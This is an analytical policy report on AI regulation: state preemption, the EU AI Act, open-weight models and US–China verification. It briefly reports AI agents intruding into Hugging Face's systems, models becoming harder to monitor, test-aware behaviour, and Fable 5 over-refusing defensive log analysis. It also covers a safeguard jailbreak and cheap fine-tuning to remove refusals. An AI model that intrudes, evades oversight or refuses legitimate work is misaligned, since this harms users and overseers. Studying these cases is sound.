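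An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a court that it conflicts with an existing federal law or the Constitution. The department could argue that SB 53 burdens commerce between states, but the Supreme Court made that harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states.

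A free-speech challenge might be stronger. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech. An AI developer could similarly object to publishing its opinions on catastrophic risk. California could reply that a safety report is closer to the factual disclosures many industries already make. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, about a year after the order.

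Congress has considered several replacements but passed none. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed suspending state laws on AI development for three years. Their 269-page draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

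Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Democrats won back control of Congress in November and have stressed the need for regulation, so the next proposals may be stricter.

### One national rule or a binding floor

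Supporters of preemption argue that a company should not have to follow 50 sets of definitions, deadlines and reporting requirements. Small companies can least afford the lawyers. A California law also affects products used across the country, although people in other states cannot vote for California's legislators. Trump and his allies add that slowing American companies would help China, and that only the federal government can weigh that danger against other dangers.

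For frontier models, the burden of differing state rules has so far been small. New York copied California's main definitions, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. Both states exempt small companies from most duties. The argument about China is weak against SB 53, because publishing a framework barely slows a company that spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing power. It would be stronger against a state law that limited how fast companies could develop AI.

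Opponents of preemption answer that removing state laws before Congress replaces them would leave no binding federal or state minimum standards specifically for frontier developers. Companies would still face ordinary lawsuits and laws against deceiving customers, but they could stop publishing their frameworks or abandon them without penalty. This would bring back some of the pressure for a race to the bottom.

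The strength of that objection depends on what replaces the state laws. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would bring back the audits that California dropped, and the Senate draft includes a power to block models, which no state law has. Either could protect the public better than SB 53 does. A three-year suspension with weak or delayed federal rules would be worse, especially while AI improves from month to month. Congress could avoid this by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules take effect, or by setting a national minimum that states can exceed, though a minimum would preserve the differences between states that companies complain about.

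### Attempts to stop or slow development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts halt unlawful or unfair business practices. One practice they object to is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

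The nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct, which limits who can use this law. Complying with SB 53 would not automatically protect the companies, because its duties add to those in other laws. If the nonprofits won, the order would bind all five companies at once, so none would fall behind the other four. But Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers could continue.

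The plaintiffs use the companies' own warnings about catastrophe as evidence. This could undermine SB 53 if companies respond by writing blander risk reports.

California legislators have also begun to propose direct limits on the speed of AI development. On December 7, Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of computing power that companies use for AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety, and make companies wait before using new models for research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, supports the bill because he thinks the danger has become urgent. He would not have endorsed it a year earlier because he feared the state would carry it out poorly or too aggressively. The cap resembles the common rule in Gan's calculation, but it would bind only companies within California's legal reach, rather than every competitor in the race.

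## European rules for AI in critical infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to any company that sells or uses AI in the EU's 27 countries, wherever the company is based. Unlike the American state laws, it sets standards for AI in critical systems as well as for the developers of frontier models. The standards for critical systems were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but less than a week before that date a new law postponed them to December 2027.

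### Which systems count as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to "high-risk" uses. For infrastructure, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists these as uses of AI as a safety component in road traffic, in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, or in critical digital infrastructure such as data centres. Payment systems are not on this list.

*Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* (ai-act-law.eu), part of the AI Act's preamble, states that the failure of a safety component could endanger lives on a large scale. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a fire alarm. Taken literally, this excludes an AI system that a power grid needs to run, although its failure might be worse.

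The EU's executive published examples in May 2026, in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). These come from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page:

| AI system | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Traffic-light control that responds to traffic | Yes |
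| Fire alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Yes |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Yes |
| Maintenance forecasts for a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | No |
| Patrol robots in a heating plant | No |
| Forecasts of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No |
| Monitoring of grid networks for hackers | No |

In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), the European Commission accepts that a faulty imbalance forecast could mislead grid staff and power traders and affect the grid's stability, but it sees no direct link between the forecasting system and the harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives some support to the opposite view, because a system whose failure "would endanger health and safety" now counts as a safety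 component even if its only purpose is to improve performance. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

Under the draft, a system is high-risk only if the organisation using it has been designated a "critical entity" by its government, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The same tool could therefore be high-risk at one grid company and not at another.

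### The duties in order

The first requirement is risk management. The provider, the company that develops and sells the system, must identify reasonably foreseeable dangers, including those from misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. One foreseeable misuse of a power grid tool is a tired operator accepting every recommendation without checking it. The provider must also test the system against thresholds it chose beforehand and continue managing the risks for as long as the system is in use.

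Training and test data must represent the conditions in which the system will work and be as complete and error-free as possible. This is difficult for a grid because its worst failures are rare. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 was the first known in Europe to spread through rising voltage, so a model trained on earlier European blackouts would have had no example of this kind of failure.

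The provider must also write technical documentation and build the system to log its activity automatically. Providers and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months. After an outage, investigators could use the logs to see what the tool had recommended and whether staff had followed those recommendations.

Staff who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its advice and stop it safely. The operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. If a tool acts within a fraction of a second, nobody can approve each action, so the provider would need other controls, such as a fixed limit on how much power the tool can redirect.

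The last group of duties concerns accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must state how accurate the system is, make sure it can cope with faults, and protect it from attackers, including those who tamper with its training data. If a high-risk system seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the provider must report it within two days.

### Who checks compliance

Providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure check their own compliance. A provider signs a declaration that its system complies and puts the CE mark on it, without needing an outside inspector or a regulator's approval.

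Once a system is on the market, national authorities can demand documents, test it or order its withdrawal. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The July amendment gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. It left critical infrastructure to national authorities, which some governments set up late.

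The law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify what engineers should test. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, should supply that detail. Once the Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that systems meeting it comply with the parts of the law it covers. Companies can use other methods but must then show that these satisfy the law.

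A hypothetical standard could require the provider of a grid tool to test its forecasts on a year of data not used to develop the model, and to report the worst errors as well as the average. The provider could not then use an average error of 1 percent to hide an error of 30 percent on one stormy night.

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported that the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work and assigns responsibility. A company could follow it fully and still sell an inaccurate tool. The standards for accuracy, data and the other technical duties were still in development.

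Companies also help write the standards they will later have to meet. In November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for more openness about this work, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### The postponement

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

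On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed the "digital omnibus", a bill to amend many parts of the AI Act at once (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Under the bill, duties for high-risk AI in infrastructure would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and guidance were ready, and no later than December 2, 2027. Parliament wanted fixed dates instead and adopted that position by 569 votes to 45, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

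The final law sets a deadline of December 2, 2027, for AI in infrastructure and the other listed uses, and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline for infrastructure.

The European Parliament and Council officially justified the delay on practical grounds, arguing that missing standards and delays in setting up national authorities would have made compliance much more expensive. But competition was also part of the case for delay. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, who wrote an influential report on Europe's competitiveness, said that the high-risk stage should be "paused until we better understand the drawbacks". More than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause that summer. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks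 welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported that banks welcomed the delay too.

The practical argument is stronger than the competitive one. The same duties apply to everyone who sells to a European grid operator, so an American or Chinese supplier would gain no advantage in Europe from looser rules at home. European operators might have received new tools later than American operators, but would have known more about how those tools fail.

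The EU's data protection authorities worried about the delay's effect on fundamental rights and asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties. A group of 127 civil society organisations called the Commission's wider plans for digital law the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She called the omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly bought time.

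The delay also penalised companies that had prepared for August 2026, because they had already spent money that less careful rivals could now put off spending. Companies that expect another postponement have less reason to prepare early.

### A grid tool installed in late 2026

Suppose a private electricity company, designated as a critical entity, installs an AI tool in November 2026 that the provider had not sold before. The tool forecasts imbalances between supply and demand and shows staff which power stations to turn up or down. It also detects anomalies and recommends when staff should cut off part of the grid. The tool is assumed to be high-risk because of these last two functions, since the first two alone would probably not make it high-risk under the draft guidelines.

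| Date | Old timetable | New timetable |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | All high-risk duties apply | No high-risk duties apply |
| December 2, 2027 | No change | Duties begin for new systems, but not for this tool unless its design changes significantly |
| August 2, 2030 | No change | The tool would have to comply if it were intended for public authorities |

The postponement could therefore exempt the tool for as long as the company uses it, not just for 13 months. Grid software can stay in use for a decade or more. The provider could also keep selling the same tool to other grid companies after December 2027, because the exemption covers every unit of a type and model that was on the market before then.

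This exemption gives providers a new reason to rush products to market. A provider that sells its first unit in November 2027 avoids duties it would have to meet if it spent two more months on testing. The exemption also discourages major safety improvements, because a significant change to the design would end it. The old timetable had a similar exemption, but the new one covers products from 16 more months, while AI is improving quickly.

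Other European rules apply in the meantime:

- **NIS2**, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, requires the grid company to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers, and to give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Changes to NIS2 were still pending in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).
- **The Critical Entities Resilience Directive** requires designated companies to assess threats such as sabotage and natural disasters and to prepare for them. For most, these duties should begin by about mid-2027.
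- **The Cyber Resilience Act** has required providers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting since September 2026. Its security requirements for new products begin in December 2027, and the first standard supporting it appeared in November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

An EU code on the cybersecurity of cross-border electricity flows may also apply. Together, these rules cover attacks on the grid and recovery from an outage fairly well. They do much less about a tool that gives bad advice in an unusual situation without having been hacked. They do not specifically require the provider to test the tool on rare events, state its accuracy, log its recommendations or let staff override it.

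The grid company can close much of this gap itself by writing the high-risk duties into its purchase contract. McCann FitzGerald point out that operators can already require this when they buy a system. The company may pay more or wait longer as a result, but a large grid operator has more bargaining power than most customers.

### Duties for the most capable models

The omnibus did not postpone the separate duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, one tenth of California's threshold.

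Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The code of practice for general-purpose AI explains these duties in more detail. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Unlike Anthropic's commitment to delay, this promise has no exception for when rivals are careless, but each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

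The code also requires a company to decide who oversees each risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who checks that the others are doing their jobs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to divide these roles. A clearer division might have helped OpenAI in July, when the leaders handling a security incident did not know about the agents' message board.

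Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the law. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, and signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. A company is legally presumed to comply only if it follows a harmonised standard, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

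The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems, so a company with €50 billion in revenue could owe €1.5 billion, hundreds of times the largest penalty in New York's law.

Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, safety groups and researchers urged the EU to follow up with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also asked it to verify the computing power and test results that companies declare.

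The AI Act may be hard to enforce in the case of the Hugging Face attack, which prompted many of these questions. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI could argue that this excludes the prototype behind most of the attack, though not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

### Do companies apply European rules worldwide?

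Some companies follow European rules worldwide instead of maintaining two versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. Apple put USB-C ports on new iPhones worldwide from 2023, ahead of an EU deadline. Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's 2018 privacy law to customers in other countries.

AI companies have also kept products out of Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld its Llama models that could process images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its main dispute was over using Europeans' personal data for training. Apple delayed its AI features on European iPhones until 2025, blaming the EU's competition rules. These decisions show that companies will give up European sales for a while, but neither company was responding mainly to the AI Act's safety duties.

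The high-risk duties have had little chance to change products worldwide because they do not apply yet. Providers would probably follow only some of them outside Europe. A provider that builds logging and a stop control into a European grid tool has little reason to remove them from the version it sells elsewhere, but it can skip the risk assessment and test reports where no law requires them.

The duties for frontier models should spread beyond Europe more easily, because training a separate, safer model for Europe would be very expensive. Tests and safeguards developed for European regulators may therefore protect people elsewhere too. It is hard to tell how much the AI Act has added so far, because the leading companies had already begun to publish safety frameworks. A company could also release a model in other countries first and bring it to Europe later.

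The EU is seeking a global agreement on AI as well as relying on the size of its market. In November, it renewed its push for an agreement and warned that fierce competition was leading companies to release powerful models without enough safety testing. According to Uuk, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, argued that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

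## Open-weight models and rivalry between the United States and China

European regulators can order a company to withdraw an unsafe product, but nobody can recall the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The strongest open-weight models come from China. How well an American or European standard protects people therefore depends partly on what Chinese companies publish.

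### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on October 23, 2026, and published the weights on November 4. Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data and from the tasks the model practised on, but kept general coding skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

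Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which models exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

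Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. Moonshot's cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The reduction looks larger when measured by failures, because the published model fails 19 percent of the tasks, twice the uncut version's 9.5 percent. But the published model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Moonshot would have found it hard to remove much more of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability without making the product worse. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a lot of extra training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it started with whatever hacking knowledge was in Kimi K3. Attackers also need ordinary programming skill to find and exploit a flaw, and coding is one of K3.1 Pro's main selling points. It scored 65.7 percent on one coding test, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent.

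This restraint has some value, because the uncut model would have been the best of the three open-weight models at hacking and the published one is not. But DeepSeek's score shows that the value is limited, since an attacker who wants the extra ability can download DeepSeek's model instead.

### Why safeguards on a downloaded model come off

A company that hosts its own model can block dangerous requests, close an attacker's account and fix weaknesses discovered later, but it cannot do any of this for a copy on someone else's computer. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that a coalition led by Nvidia defended open models in a July letter but conceded that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Gan's calculation that full publication would end the race does not account for the misuse of such copies.

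Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) did this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 and preserved its general abilities. Retraining Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost far more because it has more than 200 times as many parameters, but one group could do it once and share the result with everyone.

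Some open-weight models refuse few dangerous requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. The safety nonprofit SaferAI gave risky hacking and biology tasks to GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

Removing dangerous material before training, as Moonshot did, is harder to undo because the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered information relevant to biological weapons from the training data of small models. The models resisted later training on 300 million tokens (roughly, word fragments) of that material, though they could still use dangerous information in a user's prompt. The method probably works less well against hacking, which depends more on general skill and less on specific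 facts.

A model's size is a practical obstacle to misuse. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each. A criminal group could rent suitable servers, but most people could not run the model at home.

### How far behind open-weight models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight model, he identified the first publicly available closed model to match its score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

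Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put that lag at six to seven months on October 16, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model and Moonshot had not yet released K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, had earlier estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so the higher October figure does not show that the gap has widened.

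Measuring a model's lag in months can also obscure what it still cannot do. In July, the British institute and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) report that K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice, whereas the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. K3 also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but completed the attack in one of ten attempts. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, though the network was small and had no active defenders.

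### What an American restriction would buy

Suppose the US government had allowed only vetted customers to use the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which launched in early September 2026. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, anyone with suitable hardware could have a similarly capable hacking model by March or early April 2027. For abilities with a lag of only three months, the restriction would have delayed wide access until early December 2026.

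This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Chinese companies keep up their pace and publish their best models promptly. Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and more delays like that would lengthen the lag.
- The restriction does not slow Chinese developers. If they learn from the answers of American models, it might.
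- Nobody steals the American weights or finds a way around the restriction first.
- Two models with the same test score are equally dangerous.

Half a year is valuable if defenders use it to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same tools, but the repairs also have to reach users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

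### How Washington restricted Fable 5

In June 2026, the government restricted an American model for something that a Chinese model could already do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what happened. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case, it also produced code showing how to exploit the flaw.

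On June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its tests showed that weaker models, including Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to *Trump administration lifts export bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5*. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could show that its safeguards against hacking were robust (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face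 says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). In practice, strong limits on hacking had become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that month that progress in open-weight models had made such restrictions pointless. This argument holds for the flaws in Amazon's report, but it is too strong for the most advanced hacking abilities, where open-weight models were still months behind.

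### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

Two weeks after the controls ended, Hugging Face had to work out what intruders, later identified as OpenAI's agents, had done in its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first gave the attack logs to leading commercial models. The models blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

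The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. Staff used the model to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders in the middle of an attack cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code. David Sacks complained that it only made the United States less competitive to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. Other security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked routine defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*.

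The complaint is fair, but the government was only partly responsible. Before the June order, Anthropic had deliberately made Fable 5 block many harmless requests, and the order never covered Opus. GLM-5.2 did not fight off the attack, although some retellings claimed it did. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* points out that the Chinese model analysed the logs afterwards and did not identify the culprit. Delangue's company, Hugging Face, benefits when people use open models, but it wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

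Developers can reduce the conflict by checking who is asking. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted cyber defenders. An organisation has to join such a programme before an attack, and small hospitals and water utilities are less likely to do so than a well-known AI company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers.

Sherman argues that an American ban on Chinese models would have taken this option away. The Commerce Department considered blacklisting several Chinese AI companies in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and in July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions over claims that Chinese developers had copied American models. By September, Washington had debated a ban on open models and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A ban would mostly have bound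 companies that obey the law, because criminals could have kept the copies they had.

### Would slowing down hand China the lead?

Opponents of American limits argue that if the United States slows down, China will overtake it. People would then face the same dangers from models built under a rival government, and American officials would have less influence over how developers make them safe. This argument is reasonable against a long halt, because Chinese open-weight models are only about three months behind. It is much weaker against a measure like Anthropic's six-week training delay, which postponed dangerous capabilities by an estimated two or three days.

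One reply is that China has far less computing power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia. The shortage would matter even more if most AI research came to depend on large numbers of AI agents, which need computing power to run.

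China's best open-weight models are only months behind despite this shortage, so computing power alone does not guarantee a long American lead. Chinese developers may be catching up partly through distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation could explain why K3 was relatively weak at hacking. Fable refuses most hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers would learn little about hacking. China's commerce ministry responded to Bessent's threat of sanctions by saying the American position lacked a factual basis.

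The case for a unilateral American slowdown depends heavily on how much Chinese companies rely on American models. If they rely on them heavily, the slowdown would slow Chinese companies too, and American safeguards would partly carry over to Chinese models. If Chinese companies would advance just as fast alone, slowing down would make the United States lose its lead sooner.

The United States can also try to protect its lead by limiting China's access to chips. It has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government received 25 percent of the revenue. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, noted that the agency that stopped Fable was permissive about selling advanced chips to China. The restrictions are also hard to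 enforce. In July, the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips.

Chip controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. A developer without enough hardware to serve every customer can still gain influence if other companies run its model, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to switch to domestic chips. DeepSeek reported in December that Huawei's newest chips already handled substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

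In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that racing is dangerous even for a country that expects to win. The United States could lose the race, the rivalry could start a war, or both countries could lose control of AI. They also think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, American leaders who declare a race could provoke China to join it.

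### What China's rules cover

China regulates public chatbots more closely than the United States does. Since August 2023, its rules have required a security assessment for generative AI services that could influence public opinion. Under a 2024 technical standard, a company must sample at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90 percent of its model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions from a separate set that it should refuse.

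These tests focus on political content, discrimination, privacy and similar matters, so a model could pass them and still be good at hacking. They also apply to services offered to the public in China, so they do little to protect a foreign company from someone who has downloaded the weights. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is only guidance.

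In October 2026, the government went further and proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, AsiaOne reported. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or alter malware and restrict exports of tools that use AI to find software flaws. Officials were concerned about attacks on critical infrastructure and other targets. Moonshot announced its cuts about a week later, though it may have planned them earlier.

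The proposed rule's effect on open-weight models depends on whether China treats publishing weights as an export, and whether it counts a general coding model that can also hack as a hacking tool. If both are true, the rule could delay foreigners' access to dangerous models more than an American restriction could. Either way, the proposal is evidence against the claim that China would never accept limits on its own companies.

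### Proposals for a common rule

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July wanted the US government to help solve this problem internationally. Astral Codex Ten lists the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among the signatories. It also quotes Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI publication Transformer. He says the US government could stop the race between American companies by regulating them, but stopping the race with China requires an agreement between countries that distrust each other. He reads the letter as a call to work on treaty design, talks with China and technology to verify compliance.

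American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was easy to make because neither country had to slow its AI companies or admit inspectors. In July 2026, Hashim expected a new series of official talks to begin in September. He thought the signatories would want both countries to discuss halting uncontrolled self-improvement by AI.

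On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate it. The United States and China both belong to the G20, but its declarations are not legally binding. Faster disclosure would have helped Australia after the Medicare breach, but the compact's four subjects do not include a limit on how fast countries develop AI.

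### What each side would have to verify

If the two countries agreed not to train models above a certain size until safety tests had reached an agreed standard, the United States would worry about smuggled chips and secret Chinese data centres. China would worry about America's much larger computing capacity and about powerful models that American companies keep private. Both would need to know where the chips are, what they are being used for, and whether the models pass the tests.

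Counting chips is probably the easiest part of verifying an agreement. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could track them from the factory to a declared data centre. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. A country could still hide a stockpile built before the agreement, or spread chips over many small sites.

To check what the chips are doing, Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a method with three steps:

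1. Each chip occasionally records a short digital fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer gives inspectors a record of its training runs.
3. Inspectors repeat small parts of the training and check that the results match the fingerprints.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country secretly used 1 percent of its declared chips for a banned training run, a random check of 300 chips would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). This only works for chips that inspectors know about. The inspected country would also have to trust that nobody could tamper with the fingerprints or steal its models. Repeating the training in a secure building that both countries control might provide that assurance.

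A limit on AI research would be harder to verify than a limit on training. An AI agent that designs a better training method uses chips much like one that writes software for a customer, so inspectors might have to examine what the agents were working on. Companies would resist this because it could expose trade secrets. A limit on training size would also become less effective as training methods improved, and California's compute threshold has the same weakness.

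The third check, on safety tests, requires access to the models. Evaluators from both countries could run agreed tests on each other's models inside a secure facility. They would also have to detect a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, or a company that submits a different model from the one it uses.

A narrower agreement not to publish the weights of models above an agreed level of hacking ability would be much easier to verify. Each side could download and test the other's open-weight models without inspecting data centres. Moonshot's stated aim is already close to this rule. Governments would still have to bring in other countries with strong developers, agree on a test that companies could not easily game, and give defenders another way to get capable models. Developers would still race to build closed models, but fewer attackers would get access to the results.

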